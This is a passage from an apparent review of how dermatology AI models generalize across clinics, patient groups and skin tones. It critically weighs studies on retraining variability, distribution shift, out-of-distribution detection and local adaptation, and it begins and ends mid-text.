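D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to allow for this. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test cases to make random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, then measured how much the ten copies' accuracies varied within each random group. Repeating the shuffle shows how much variation to expect when a group has nothing to do with skin type. The p value is the share of shuffles that produce at least as much variation as the real group.

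| Skin type | Test cases | p value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the results for type IV varied more than the group's size would readily explain. This is weak evidence, because four independent tests would produce at least one p value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time even if skin type made no difference. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also consider the type V group too small to characterize reliably, so its p value of 0.42 doesn't show that the retrained models perform consistently on it.

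Type IV also made up nearly a third of Liu and colleagues' development cases, so the experiment does not show that a shortage of images makes a network's behavior less predictable. Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence that it does. It tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and their AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007).

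Although the experiment's evidence on skin type is weak, it shows that a subgroup test result applies only to the copy of the model that the developer tested. Another copy trained the same way may have a different gap between patient groups. A company that retrains its product on new images therefore needs to repeat its subgroup tests, even if it changes nothing else and overall accuracy stays the same.

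A developer could train ten copies and keep the one with the smallest gap. That gap would be partly due to luck, so the developer would need to confirm the result on new cases. The developer could also average the predictions of several copies, which should smooth out some of the differences between them but would not remove an error that all the copies make. Liu and colleagues' system already averaged the predictions of six networks, so it may have been more stable than the single copies that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

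### From the United States to Colombia

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 12,024 cases from the same US practice and tested on 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia. The model predicted the same 27 classes as Liu and colleagues' system but used a different network. Its only inputs were photographs, age and sex, because the Colombian records lacked the medical histories. The researchers trained ten copies of the model and averaged their results.

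The table gives top-3 accuracy for adults, with the number of test cases in brackets.

| Group | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 89.0% (1,221) | 79.0% (1,115, including girls) |
| Men | 87.8% (703) | 79.9% (728, including boys) |
| Age 18–29 | 88.5% (563) | 81.9% (314) |
| Age 30–44 | 88.4% (548) | 80.2% (340) |
| Age 45–64 | 88.9% (619) | 74.7% (419) |
| Age 65 and over | 87.8% (194) | 69.0% (226) |

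The largest difference between adult age groups rose from 1.05 points in the United States to 12.86 in Colombia. The difference between the sexes stayed small. A developer who saw only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair.

Averaging ten copies of the model reduces the effect of their random starts, but not the uncertainty from the choice of patients, because all ten were tested on the same ones. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the gap between the youngest and oldest Colombian adults at between 5 and 20 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. The US estimate of 1.05 is also imprecise. With only 194 cases in the oldest group, the test could have missed a true gap of five or six points.

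The Colombian data also included 544 children. The US training data contained only adults, yet the model's top-3 accuracy on the children was 85%, higher than in any Colombian adult group. The children may have had conditions that were easier to recognize.

Schrouff and colleagues' main analysis compares ages and sexes, so the jump to 12.86 points is not evidence of a skin-tone gap. A supplement compares skin types, grouped as I–II, III–IV, V–VI and unknown. The largest difference was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, but the types V–VI group had only 53 US cases and 131 Colombian ones. If a model were right about 88% of the time on 53 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 77% to 94%. The data cannot rule out a substantial skin-tone gap in either country.

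### Tracing what changed

To find out why the age gap grew, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Age and sex affect which diseases people get, and both demographics and disease affect what the photographs show. The researchers then asked which parts of this picture the change of country affected directly. In the graph, each direct effect is an arrow from the environment, meaning the place and system of care that supplied the data:

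- An arrow to demographics means that the patients differ in age or sex.
- An arrow to disease means that patients of the same age and sex have different diseases.
- An arrow to the images means that patients of the same age and sex, with the same disease, have different photographs. Different cameras could cause this.

Comparing patients' age and sex across the two countries tests the first arrow. The median age was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia, while the mix of sexes was similar, so the environment affected age.

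Disease is harder to test because the older Colombian patients would have had somewhat different diseases anyway. Schrouff and colleagues handled this by reweighting the cases so that both datasets had the same mix of ages and sexes:

weight of a case ∝ 1 / (how common its combination of age and sex is in its own dataset)

A disease might affect 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones in both countries. If 80% of US patients and 50% of Colombian patients are young, 14% of the US patients and 20% of the Colombian ones will have it. Weighting the two age groups equally makes the figure 20% in both countries. If the disease affected 40% of old Colombian patients instead of 30%, the weighted figures would be 20% in the US and 25% in Colombia, and the remaining difference would point to a direct effect of the environment.

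The researchers trained a classifier to predict the country from age and sex and used its predictions to calculate the weights. They then compared the weighted frequency of each of the 27 classes, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. Three classes differed significantly. Among women aged 65 or over, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data.

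To compare the images, the researchers weighted the cases to balance disease as well as age and sex. Photographs have too many pixels to compare individually, so they used a model trained on the US data to reduce each case to a short list of numbers relevant to diagnosis. One of these numbers still differed between the countries after weighting. Older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth, also had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States. Liu and colleagues had found that extra photographs improve accuracy, so this difference probably doesn't explain the worse results in older Colombians.

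All three arrows were therefore present, which Schrouff and colleagues call a compound shift. They checked the method by comparing the US data with itself, where it wrongly detected differences in about 2% to 8.5% of tests, close to the intended 5%. They also removed some young acne patients from one copy of the data, and the method correctly detected the changes in age and disease without flagging a change in the images.

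Even with these checks, the method depends on the researchers drawing the right graph, and it can miss a difference if the sample is small or the short list of numbers leaves it out.

### When a fair result carries over

Schrouff and colleagues use the graph to work out when a gap between groups should stay the same in a new place. One of their measures is equalized odds. For a test that detects a single disease, equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. Any gap in these measures carries over unchanged if

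inputs ⟂ environment | disease, demographics

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of," and the vertical bar means "once we know." Any particular set of photographs must be as likely to come from a 70-year-old woman with psoriasis in Colombia as from one in the United States. If that is true for every combination of age, sex and disease, the model will make the same errors equally often in both countries.

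A change in the images would violate this condition. Changes in patients' ages or in how common each disease is would not do so by themselves, because the condition already compares people with the same traits and disease. The arrow from the environment to the images is therefore why an equalized-odds gap was not guaranteed to carry over to Colombia.

However, the 12.86-point gap is in top-3 accuracy across 27 classes, which also depends on which conditions the patients had. Older Colombians may have had more of the conditions that the model classified less accurately. Results for individual conditions suggest that this is only part of the explanation. For moles, accuracy fell with age in both countries. For seborrheic keratosis, it rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, so the relationship between age and accuracy differed between the countries even within a single condition.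 These comparisons rest on few cases, and the researchers did not estimate how much each cause contributed to the gap.

### Models made fair on their own data

In a larger test of whether fairness carries over, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used ordinary training and several methods designed to reduce gaps, including GroupDRO, which the Stanford team had also tried, and DANN, which trains a network to discard information about the patient's group. On the Boston data, these methods closed a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed, with little loss of overall performance.

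Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

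The study's evidence on skin is much thinner. An earlier version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used 32,259 images from the ISIC archive to compare error rates by age and sex. The gaps were under 2 points, even with ordinary training. The paper did not compare skin tones or test the skin models on images from another source. The US results in Schrouff and colleagues' study were just as reassuring about age, so a small gap on ISIC's own images is weak evidence of how the models would perform at a new clinic.

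The earlier version also includes a formula for separating an existing gap from one that appears after a move:

gap in the new place = gap at home + (accuracy lost by the worse-off group − accuracy lost by the better-off group)

In Schrouff and colleagues' figures, the youngest and oldest adults were only 0.7 points apart in the United States. In Colombia, the model's performance fell by 6.7 points for the youngest group and 18.9 for the oldest, which widened the gap to 12.9 points (0.7 + 18.9 − 6.7). Without the US gap, the Colombian gap would still have been 12.2 points.

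Correcting a model in the setting where it was developed can widen gaps between patient groups elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions of a model for long stays in intensive care to equalize errors across age groups in general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but increased it in specialist heart units from about 7 points to 11.4.

Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the model whose internal representation contains the least information about patients' demographics. Across 42 comparisons on chest X-rays, this led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A developer can do this without any data from the new hospital. The method may work less well for skin images, because a network may need to take skin tone into account to recognize inflammation. Yang and colleagues also warn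 against removing demographic information that has a causal link to disease.

### Adding data from other places

Training on patients from more places is a more direct remedy, but the choice of places matters. Schrouff and colleagues roughly doubled the US training data by adding cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, then tested the new model in Colombia. The largest age gap was still 11.4 points. This figure seems to refer to top-1 accuracy, on which the original model's gap was 11.5 points, so the extra data barely changed it. The added patients were older, with a median age of 58, and many had cancer, so they made the training data more varied but not much more like the Colombian data.

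Ktena, Wiles and colleagues had more success with synthetic images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), which used data from the same three regions. They trained an image generator on labeled US photographs and unlabeled ones from Australia and Colombia, then used it to produce extra training images balanced between the sexes. In the hardest test, the real training data included at most 100 examples from the underrepresented sex. Adding synthetic images raised sensitivity for three skin cancers on the Australian data by 63.5% relative to the original model and reduced the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5.

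These gains came partly from a shortage the researchers had created by removing real images. The generator was also trained on unlabeled photographs from Australia, which the original model was not, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the synthetic images themselves and how much from early exposure to data from the new clinics. The study shows that photographs can be useful without diagnoses, which are often the expensive part to obtain. Its main skin results concern sex, so it remains unknown whether the method would narrow a skin-tone gap.

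### What developers can check before launch

A developer can retrain a model several times without finding any new patients. In Schrouff and colleagues' study, training and tuning one skin model took 24 to 30 hours on 28 TPUs, Google's specialized processors. A large company can afford to train ten copies, but the expense would be significant for a small one. A hospital that buys the model usually can't retrain it, because it has neither the training data nor the code. The US teledermatology images are not public, although *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* states that outsiders can apply to use them for non-commercial purposes, for a fee.

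Checking how well a system works at a new site requires labeled cases from that site, with each patient's age, sex and skin type. Developers often lack these before launch because the clinic has had no reason to collect them. Many also don't report results for the groups they could check. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of systems that combine several kinds of medical data, finds that most studies give only overall performance.

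Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a system at a new site without letting it influence care, then retraining it on local data if necessary. Such a trial would collect the missing cases, but getting enough could take a long time. A test needs about 290 cases in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% accuracy in one and 70% in the other. Types V–VI made up 2.7% of Liu and colleagues' test set. At that rate, finding 290 cases on dark skin would mean collecting about 10,700 cases, nearly three times as many as they tested. At the 7.1% share in the Colombian data, it would take about 4,100.

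## Tests that separate missing diseases from missing skin tones

Schrouff and colleagues could not determine how much of the age gap in Colombia came from differences in disease. Comparisons of skin tone have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on images of growths on light skin, and the model then misdiagnoses eczema on a dark-skinned patient. The cause may be the patient's skin tone, the absence of eczema from the training data, or both.

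Which photographs a developer should collect depends on whether the gap comes mainly from missing skin tones or missing diseases. Pictures of growths on dark skin should help if skin tone is the main cause, but pictures of eczema on any skin would help more if the missing disease is. Kunwor and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly blamed missing skin tones, and that a wider range of skin tones will not close the gap on its own if missing diseases matter more.

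Separating the two causes takes four measurements of accuracy. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Disease in the training data | 80% | 74% |
| Disease absent from the training data | 40% | 20% |

In this example, accuracy is 6 points lower for dark skin than for light skin when the disease is in the training data, and 20 points lower when it is missing. Accuracy is 60 points lower for a dark-skinned patient with the missing disease than for a light-skinned patient with the disease in the training data. Skin tone accounts for 6 of those 60 points if the calculation changes skin tone first, and 20 if it changes disease first. Each of the main studies has measured only part of such a table.

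### The 2019 ISIC challenge

The 2019 ISIC challenge was an early large test of how AI handles diseases missing from its training data. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analyzed the entries of 64 teams in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. The training set had 25,331 dermoscopic images of eight kinds of lesion. The test set also contained other conditions, including scars, infections, eczema and psoriasis. The teams knew this and could answer "not trained."

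The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on test images from HAM10000 but 58.8% on images from a Barcelona hospital that the organizers had chosen to reflect ordinary practice. Accuracy was lower there even though the same hospital had supplied some of the training images.

The untrained conditions were the hardest. The top-ranked algorithm recognized only 1.6% of them as untrained, and the top 25 averaged 11%, the same as picking one of the nine answers at random. These 25 algorithms labeled 47.1% of the untrained conditions as cancer, usually basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many scars and rashes. They diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in 36% of the images of inflammatory diseases such as eczema. In a separate comparison, dermatologists recognized 26% of the untrained conditions as untrained, while the algorithms as a whole recognized 6%.

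However, most of the fall in balanced accuracy occurred on diseases the algorithms had been trained to recognize. Across all entries, the median was 0.68 on HAM10000, 0.49 on the Barcelona images of the eight trained diseases, and 0.42 once the untrained conditions were included. The top algorithms did worse on some lesions that looked unusual, correctly identifying 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of moles without pigment.

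Balanced accuracy also gives the untrained conditions little weight. They count as one class in nine, so scoring zero on them would lower an average of 0.49 to 0.44. But they made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. In a clinic where a quarter of patients had such conditions, nearly all of those patients would get a wrong answer.

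The challenge shows that missing diseases cause errors, but the images had no skin-tone labels, so the results can't be used to compare this effect with that of skin tone.

### Why a classifier gives a wrong answer with confidence

A standard classifier has to divide its confidence among the diseases it knows. Its last layer gives each disease a score, z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

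p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network is trained only on basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and moles. A typical basal cell carcinoma might get scores of 2, 0 and 0, which softmax converts to a 79% probability of basal cell carcinoma. A patch of eczema might match all three badly and get scores of −8, −10 and −10. The network would still give basal cell carcinoma a probability of 79%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, note that networks often give unfamiliar images a wrong label with unjustifiably high probability.

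Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such images before the system returns a diagnosis. A detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is, and the system refers the case to a clinician if that score passes a threshold. One such score, called energy, uses the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

In the example, the energy is −2.2 for the typical cancer and 7.8 for the eczema, so a threshold between them would separate the two.

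Other detectors use the embedding, the network's list of numbers for an image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the center of the nearest known disease:

distance² = min over diseases c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here x is the image's embedding, μ_c is the average embedding for disease c, and Σ describes how much embeddings for the same disease usually vary in each direction. This kind of detector fails if the network represents eczema and basal cell carcinoma in the same way, for instance because it has learned little about them except that both are pink.

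### How well detectors work on skin images

Detectors still miss many unfamiliar skin images. The best results in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) were an AUROC of 0.73 on the Skin40 image collection and 0.86 on the ISIC-4 collection. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one. The false-positive rates were 74% on Skin40 and 56% on ISIC-4. This rate is usually defined as the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so most unfamiliar images would still have received a diagnosis.

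Rare diseases make unknown diseases harder to detect. Anudeep and Sundaresan explain that a network trained on few examples of a disease represents it poorly, so a detector can mistake that disease for an unknown one, or the reverse. Their system combines three classifiers, one for common diseases, one for rare diseases and one balanced between the two, with a fourth component trained to recognize outliers. On ISIC 2019 images, it reduced the average false-positive rate by 13% compared with earlier methods. The tests covered unseen diseases, corrupted images and everyday photographs, so the average improvement is a poor measure of how often the system would catch an unfamiliar rash.

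Training a network to ignore differences between image sources can stop detectors from telling those sources apart. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined networks trained to hide whether an image was a dermoscopic one from ISIC or a smartphone photograph from PAD-UFES-20. The training resembles the CDANN method that the Stanford team tried on DeepDerm. Eight detectors had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.45 at distinguishing the two kinds of image, worse than guessing. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples of both kinds reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the networks still held the information, but not in a form the detectors could use.

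For comparison, five of the detectors averaged 0.83 on an ordinary network. Tran does not attribute the whole difference to the training method, because this was only one network and its design was different. The experiment also tested a new kind of image rather than a new disease. The result is a reason to recheck a detector after any attempt to make a model fairer by hiding group differences.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies that report detection of unfamiliar images by skin tone. Kim and colleagues trained a network on ISIC 2019 images, leaving out two of the eight diseases, then tested detectors on those two diseases and on ordinary photographs from another collection. They estimated skin tone from pixel color, a method that introduces errors. The detectors found unfamiliar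 images more reliably on darker skin, probably because the training data had too few images of dark skin, according to Kim and colleagues.

Better detection helps patients whose disease really is unfamiliar. But if the detectors were responding to skin color, they would also reject familiar diseases on dark skin, and dark-skinned patients would more often get no answer. Checking this would require false-alarm rates on familiar diseases for each skin tone, but Kim and colleagues divided only the unfamiliar images by tone.

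### Google's model at Stanford

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested more directly whether skin tone or disease explains a model's errors. Their system chooses among 419 conditions and is related to Liu and colleagues' earlier one. They applied it to 2,500 Stanford Health Care cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Clinic staff took most of the photographs, and patients took the rest. Three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis from the photographs and notes.

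The model's top-3 accuracy was 82.6% on unused cases from the same sources as its training data. At Stanford, it was 73.6% on clinic photographs and 70.7% on patients' own photographs. Infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common at Stanford than in Google's data, while acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were less common.

The team then resampled the Stanford cases so that their condition mix matched Google's development data.

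| Top-3 accuracy | Clinic photos, original mix | Clinic photos, matched mix | Patient photos, original mix | Patient photos, matched mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 73.6% | 83.6% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Stanford dermatologists | 78.7% | 77.3% | 87.3% | 88.9% |

Matching raised the model's accuracy by 10.0 points on clinic photographs and 8.4 on patients' photographs. The dermatologists' accuracy hardly changed, so the matched cases were not simply easier for everyone. This is good evidence that the model's errors depended on which conditions patients had.

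The size of the effect is less certain, because the opposite adjustment gives a smaller effect. When the team resampled Google's test cases to match Stanford's mix of diseases, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%. That accounts for 3.7 points of the 9-point accuracy gap between Google's cases and Stanford's clinic photographs. The team matched the cases on only 11 broad categories, such as infections and growths, so the specific diseases within each category may still have differed. Unfamiliar cameras or patients could also explain some of the remaining gap.

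### How much the Stanford study reveals about skin tone

Rikhye and colleagues used a regression to examine which features of a case were associated with errors. Several categories of condition were significantly associated with the model's accuracy, but age, sex and skin type were not.

This is weak evidence that skin tone made no difference, because only 63 patients had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and 536 had no recorded type. The preprint of the same study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024), reports accuracy on clinic photographs of 66.8% for types I–II, 65.6% for III–IV and 62.3% for V–VI. The 95% interval for types V–VI runs from 49% to 74%. By a rough calculation, accuracy for types V–VI could be anywhere from 8 points higher to 17 points lower than for types I–II.

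The regression also held the category of condition constant. If the model did worse on dark-skinned patients because they more often had conditions it identified poorly, the regression would attribute those errors to the conditions rather than to skin tone. That is appropriate for identifying a cause, but the patients would still receive worse advice.

### Four ways to adapt the model

Rikhye and colleagues set aside a fifth of the Stanford cases for adapting the model and measured the results on the rest. They tried four approaches, each requiring different data or computing power:

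- **Recalibrating the scores.** The team divided the scores by a "temperature" before applying softmax. Dividing them all by the same number would leave their order unchanged and could not improve top-3 accuracy, so the team fitted a separate temperature for each category of condition.
- **Matching the training mix.** They resampled Google's training cases to resemble Stanford's mix of conditions, then retrained the model.
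- **Adding local cases.** They added Stanford cases to the training data, drawing more heavily on conditions that were uncommon in Google's data, and retrained the whole model.
- **Retraining the last layer.** They used the same extra cases but adjusted only the layer that turns the internal representation into diagnoses.

| Method | Clinic photos | Patient photos |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 72.6% | 69.7% |
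| Recalibrated scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Matched training mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Random local cases, whole model | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Mostly uncommon conditions, whole model | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Mostly uncommon conditions, last layer only | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Stanford dermatologists, for comparison | 77.8% | 86.8% |

The comparison between random and selected local cases is the most informative. Both sets came from the same hospital, cameras and patient population, but the selected cases raised accuracy on clinic photographs by 9.5 points more than the random cases did. This supports the view that missing diseases were a large part of the problem. On patients' photographs, the difference was only 3.1 points, well within the margin of error.

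Retraining only the last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole model. The network had apparently already learned useful visual features for the uncommon conditions, and mainly needed to learn which diagnoses those features indicated. A hospital could retrain the last layer with little computing power if the developer gave it access to the model, but it would still need labeled cases. Even recalibration, which does not train on new images, used diagnoses from the 20% of Stanford's cases that the team had set aside.

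Rikhye and colleagues report that adding local cases did not change how performance varied across demographic groups. The preprint's figures support this poorly. After retraining, the model's accuracy on clinic photographs is between 75% and 82% for every skin-type group, including patients of unknown type, but the overall accuracy, which should fall within that range, is at least 83.7%. Many of the interval limits are identical to those for dermatologists in another table, which suggests a copying error.

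### A cancer model on unfamiliar conditions

In September 2026, Kunwor and colleagues used public data to compare the effects of disease and skin tone. They trained a network on images of growths from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, almost all of them dermoscopic. They compared it with two foundation models for dermatology, DermLIP and MONET, and with DINOv3, a vision model with no special training in dermatology.

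They froze all four networks and used them only to turn images into embeddings. For each test, they trained a linear probe on the embeddings of some patients and tested it on those of others. The in-domain test used the eight kinds of growth from the cancer images. The test of unfamiliar conditions used SCIN, Google's crowdsourced photo dataset, with its diagnoses sorted into seven categories, such as inflammatory, infectious and vascular. In the skin tone test, the probe classified images from DDI as benign or malignant.

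| Measure | Cancer model | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, in-domain | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy, SCIN | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Skin-tone gap on DDI | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.03–0.28 | 0.03–0.26 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.05–0.31 |

The skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst scores among three groups of skin types (I–II, III–IV and V–VI). The cancer model did worst on the lightest group and DINOv3 on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that missing diseases matter more than missing skin tones, because the cancer model's score fell by 0.41 on SCIN, while the skin-tone gaps were between 0.10 and 0.18.

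The probes were trained on SCIN's own images and categories, yet the cancer model scored only 0.21 with those labels available. This result partly answers the objection that a cancer model must fail on eczema because it has no label for it.

### The neighbor-purity check

Kunwor and colleagues also tested the embeddings without training a classifier. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same diagnosis. The average share is called neighbor purity. If a network captures the signs that distinguish eczema from ringworm, the neighbors of an eczema image should mostly show eczema too.

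Some neighbors will match by chance, especially when one category dominates. The researchers therefore subtracted the purity expected from random neighbors:

lift = average purity − Σ_i p_i²

Here p_i is the share of images in category i. If 80% of images are in one category and 20% are in another, random neighbors match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A measured purity of 74% would be a lift of only 0.06.

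The cancer model had a lift of 0.42 on its own kind of images but 0.06 on SCIN, so its embeddings contained little structure that matched SCIN's categories. On SCIN, DermLIP had 0.23, DINOv3 0.16 and MONET 0.14. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that narrow training discards details that don't help to tell a melanoma from a mole but are essential for telling eczema from ringworm. DINOv3's result supports this, because it had no dermatology training yet beat the cancer model, which was trained on more than 35,000 images of skin.

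The lift is not fully comparable between datasets because its maximum, 1 − Σp_i², is smaller when one category dominates. The embeddings also ranged in length from 512 to 2,048 numbers, which can affect how neighbors group together. Neither problem is likely to explain why the cancer model did so much worse than the others on the same SCIN images.

The poor embeddings limited how much new labels could help. A probe trained on only ten examples from each SCIN category scored 0.41 with DermLIP and 0.19 with the cancer model. Surprisingly, DermLIP scored only 0.36 with the full training set of thousands of images. This suggests that the probes trained on the full set were poorly tuned, and that the SCIN scores understate what the embeddings can support.

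### Does the comparison hold up?

The skin-tone gaps are too uncertain to show whether skin tone or disease has the larger effect. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and most of those showed benign lesions. Suppose each group had 15 cancers and 45 benign lesions, and a model had a 60% chance of classifying any image correctly, regardless of skin tone. Chance alone would make the best and worst scores among three such groups differ by about 0.12 on average, close to the gaps Kunwor and colleagues measured.

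A gap between the best and worst groups can never be negative, so the fact that the published intervals all lie above zero is not evidence of a real difference. The test could also miss a large difference, because under the same assumptions the margin of error for the difference between light and dark skin is about 0.20 in either direction.

The tasks also have different numbers of classes. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on two classes, 0.14 on seven and 0.125 on eight, so a loss of 0.10 is a larger share of the possible improvement over guessing on DDI than on SCIN. For K classes, this formula puts guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

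corrected score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The cancer model's in-domain score becomes (0.62 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.57, and its SCIN score becomes (0.21 − 0.143) / 0.857 = 0.08. The same rescaling doubles the gaps on the two-class DDI task.

| Model | Fall on SCIN, original | Skin-tone gap, original | Fall on SCIN, corrected | Skin-tone gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
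| DermLIP | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| MONET | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| DINOv3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Kunwor and colleagues write that the disease effect dominates in all four models, but on the corrected scale it clearly exceeds the skin-tone gap only for the cancer model. The skin-tone gap is larger than the disease effect for DermLIP and DINOv3, and for DINOv3 it was already larger before the correction. These larger gaps do not show that skin tone matters more, because the correction doubles the noise along with the gaps, and chance alone would produce a corrected gap of about 0.25.

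The fall on SCIN has other possible causes. SCIN consists of ordinary photographs, while the cancer images were mostly dermoscopic, so both the image type and the diseases were new to the cancer model. SCIN's patients also had a wider range of skin tones, and its diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy. Two of the seven categories had fewer than 50 images each, but each category counts for a seventh of the score.

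Comparing models on the same SCIN task avoids some of these problems. The cancer model scored 0.15 below DermLIP and 0.10 below DINOv3. These gaps are much smaller than its 0.41 drop from the in-domain test, and they are a better indication of how much narrow training lowers performance, though the models also differ in design and in how much data their developers used.

### What each side can still argue

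The Stanford study provides the best evidence for emphasizing missing diseases. Changing the mix of conditions altered the model's accuracy but hardly affected the dermatologists', and adding uncommon conditions helped more than adding random cases from the same clinics. Kunwor and colleagues also provide good evidence that a network trained only on growths is a poor starting point for diagnosing rashes. Neither study had enough dark-skinned patients to show that skin tone matters less than missing diseases.

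Those who emphasize skin tone can cite experiments that hold disease more nearly constant. On Fitzpatrick17k, networks trained on light skin differed in accuracy from those trained on dark skin when tested on the same photographs of type IV skin. On DDI, two of the three models still had a lower AUROC on dark skin after the Stanford team removed the uncommon diseases. Both experiments also have confounders, and DDI contains only lesions that a doctor had biopsied.

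Kunwor and colleagues measured the skin-tone gap only on DDI's biopsied lesions and the disease effect only on SCIN, and they acknowledge that they could not measure how the two combine. This matters for the patient with eczema, because redness can be hard to see on dark skin, so skin tone could affect the diagnosis of rashes more than that of growths. Pham and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in dermoscopy, where there is too little evidence to tell whether apparent differences on darker skin come from pigment, the mix of lesions, their place on the body, the photography or the choice of patients.

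The two gaps often occur together. Archives built to detect skin cancer lack both dark skin and the infections and rashes common in many clinics in Africa and South Asia. Adding more moles on dark skin would leave eczema missing, while adding eczema on light skin could train a network to rely on redness. Photographs of eczema on dark skin address both gaps, so a developer can collect them without first settling which gap explains the unequal performance.

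The dispute matters more when a developer can afford to collect images of only some of the missing combinations of disease and skin tone. Researchers could train copies of one network on equally large datasets that contain eczema on light skin only, on dark skin only, on both or on neither, then test every copy on the same patients. Ktena and colleagues used a related approach, skewing their training data by skin tone, age or sex to separate the effects of those traits from other differences between clinics.

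If the accuracies were those in the invented table, such a test would need about 300 cases in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of showing that skin tone matters more for an unfamiliar disease than for a familiar one. About 600 of those cases would have to be on dark skin, and DDI has 207.

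## Doctors using AI advice on light and dark skin

The tests so far scored models on their own answers. In practice, a doctor or patient usually decides what to do with the model's answer, so the final diagnosis can be much more or less accurate than the model. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which 2,345 members of the public tried to name the conditions in other people's cases. With their usual tools, such as web searches, 8% named the condition correctly. With a list of possible conditions from an AI, 23% did. Even in a third group, whose list included diagnoses from a panel of dermatologists, only 36% did.

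Doctors may also follow good advice more readily for some patients than for others. If they do, a model that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still lead to unequal diagnoses.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility online with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. The main results come from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who diagnosed at least ten images and passed an attention check.

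The 364 images showed 46 diseases that looked inflammatory. About 78% showed one of eight main diseases, which three dermatologists had picked as most likely to show a gap between skin tones. These included eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a skin cancer that can resemble a rash. The six Fitzpatrick skin types were about equally common, and the team counted types I–IV as light (68% of images) and V–VI as dark (32%).

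For each image, the doctor typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. If the AI's answer differed, the website displayed it and let the doctor make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. After every case, the website revealed the correct diagnosis. The doctors knew that the AI made mistakes but not how often.

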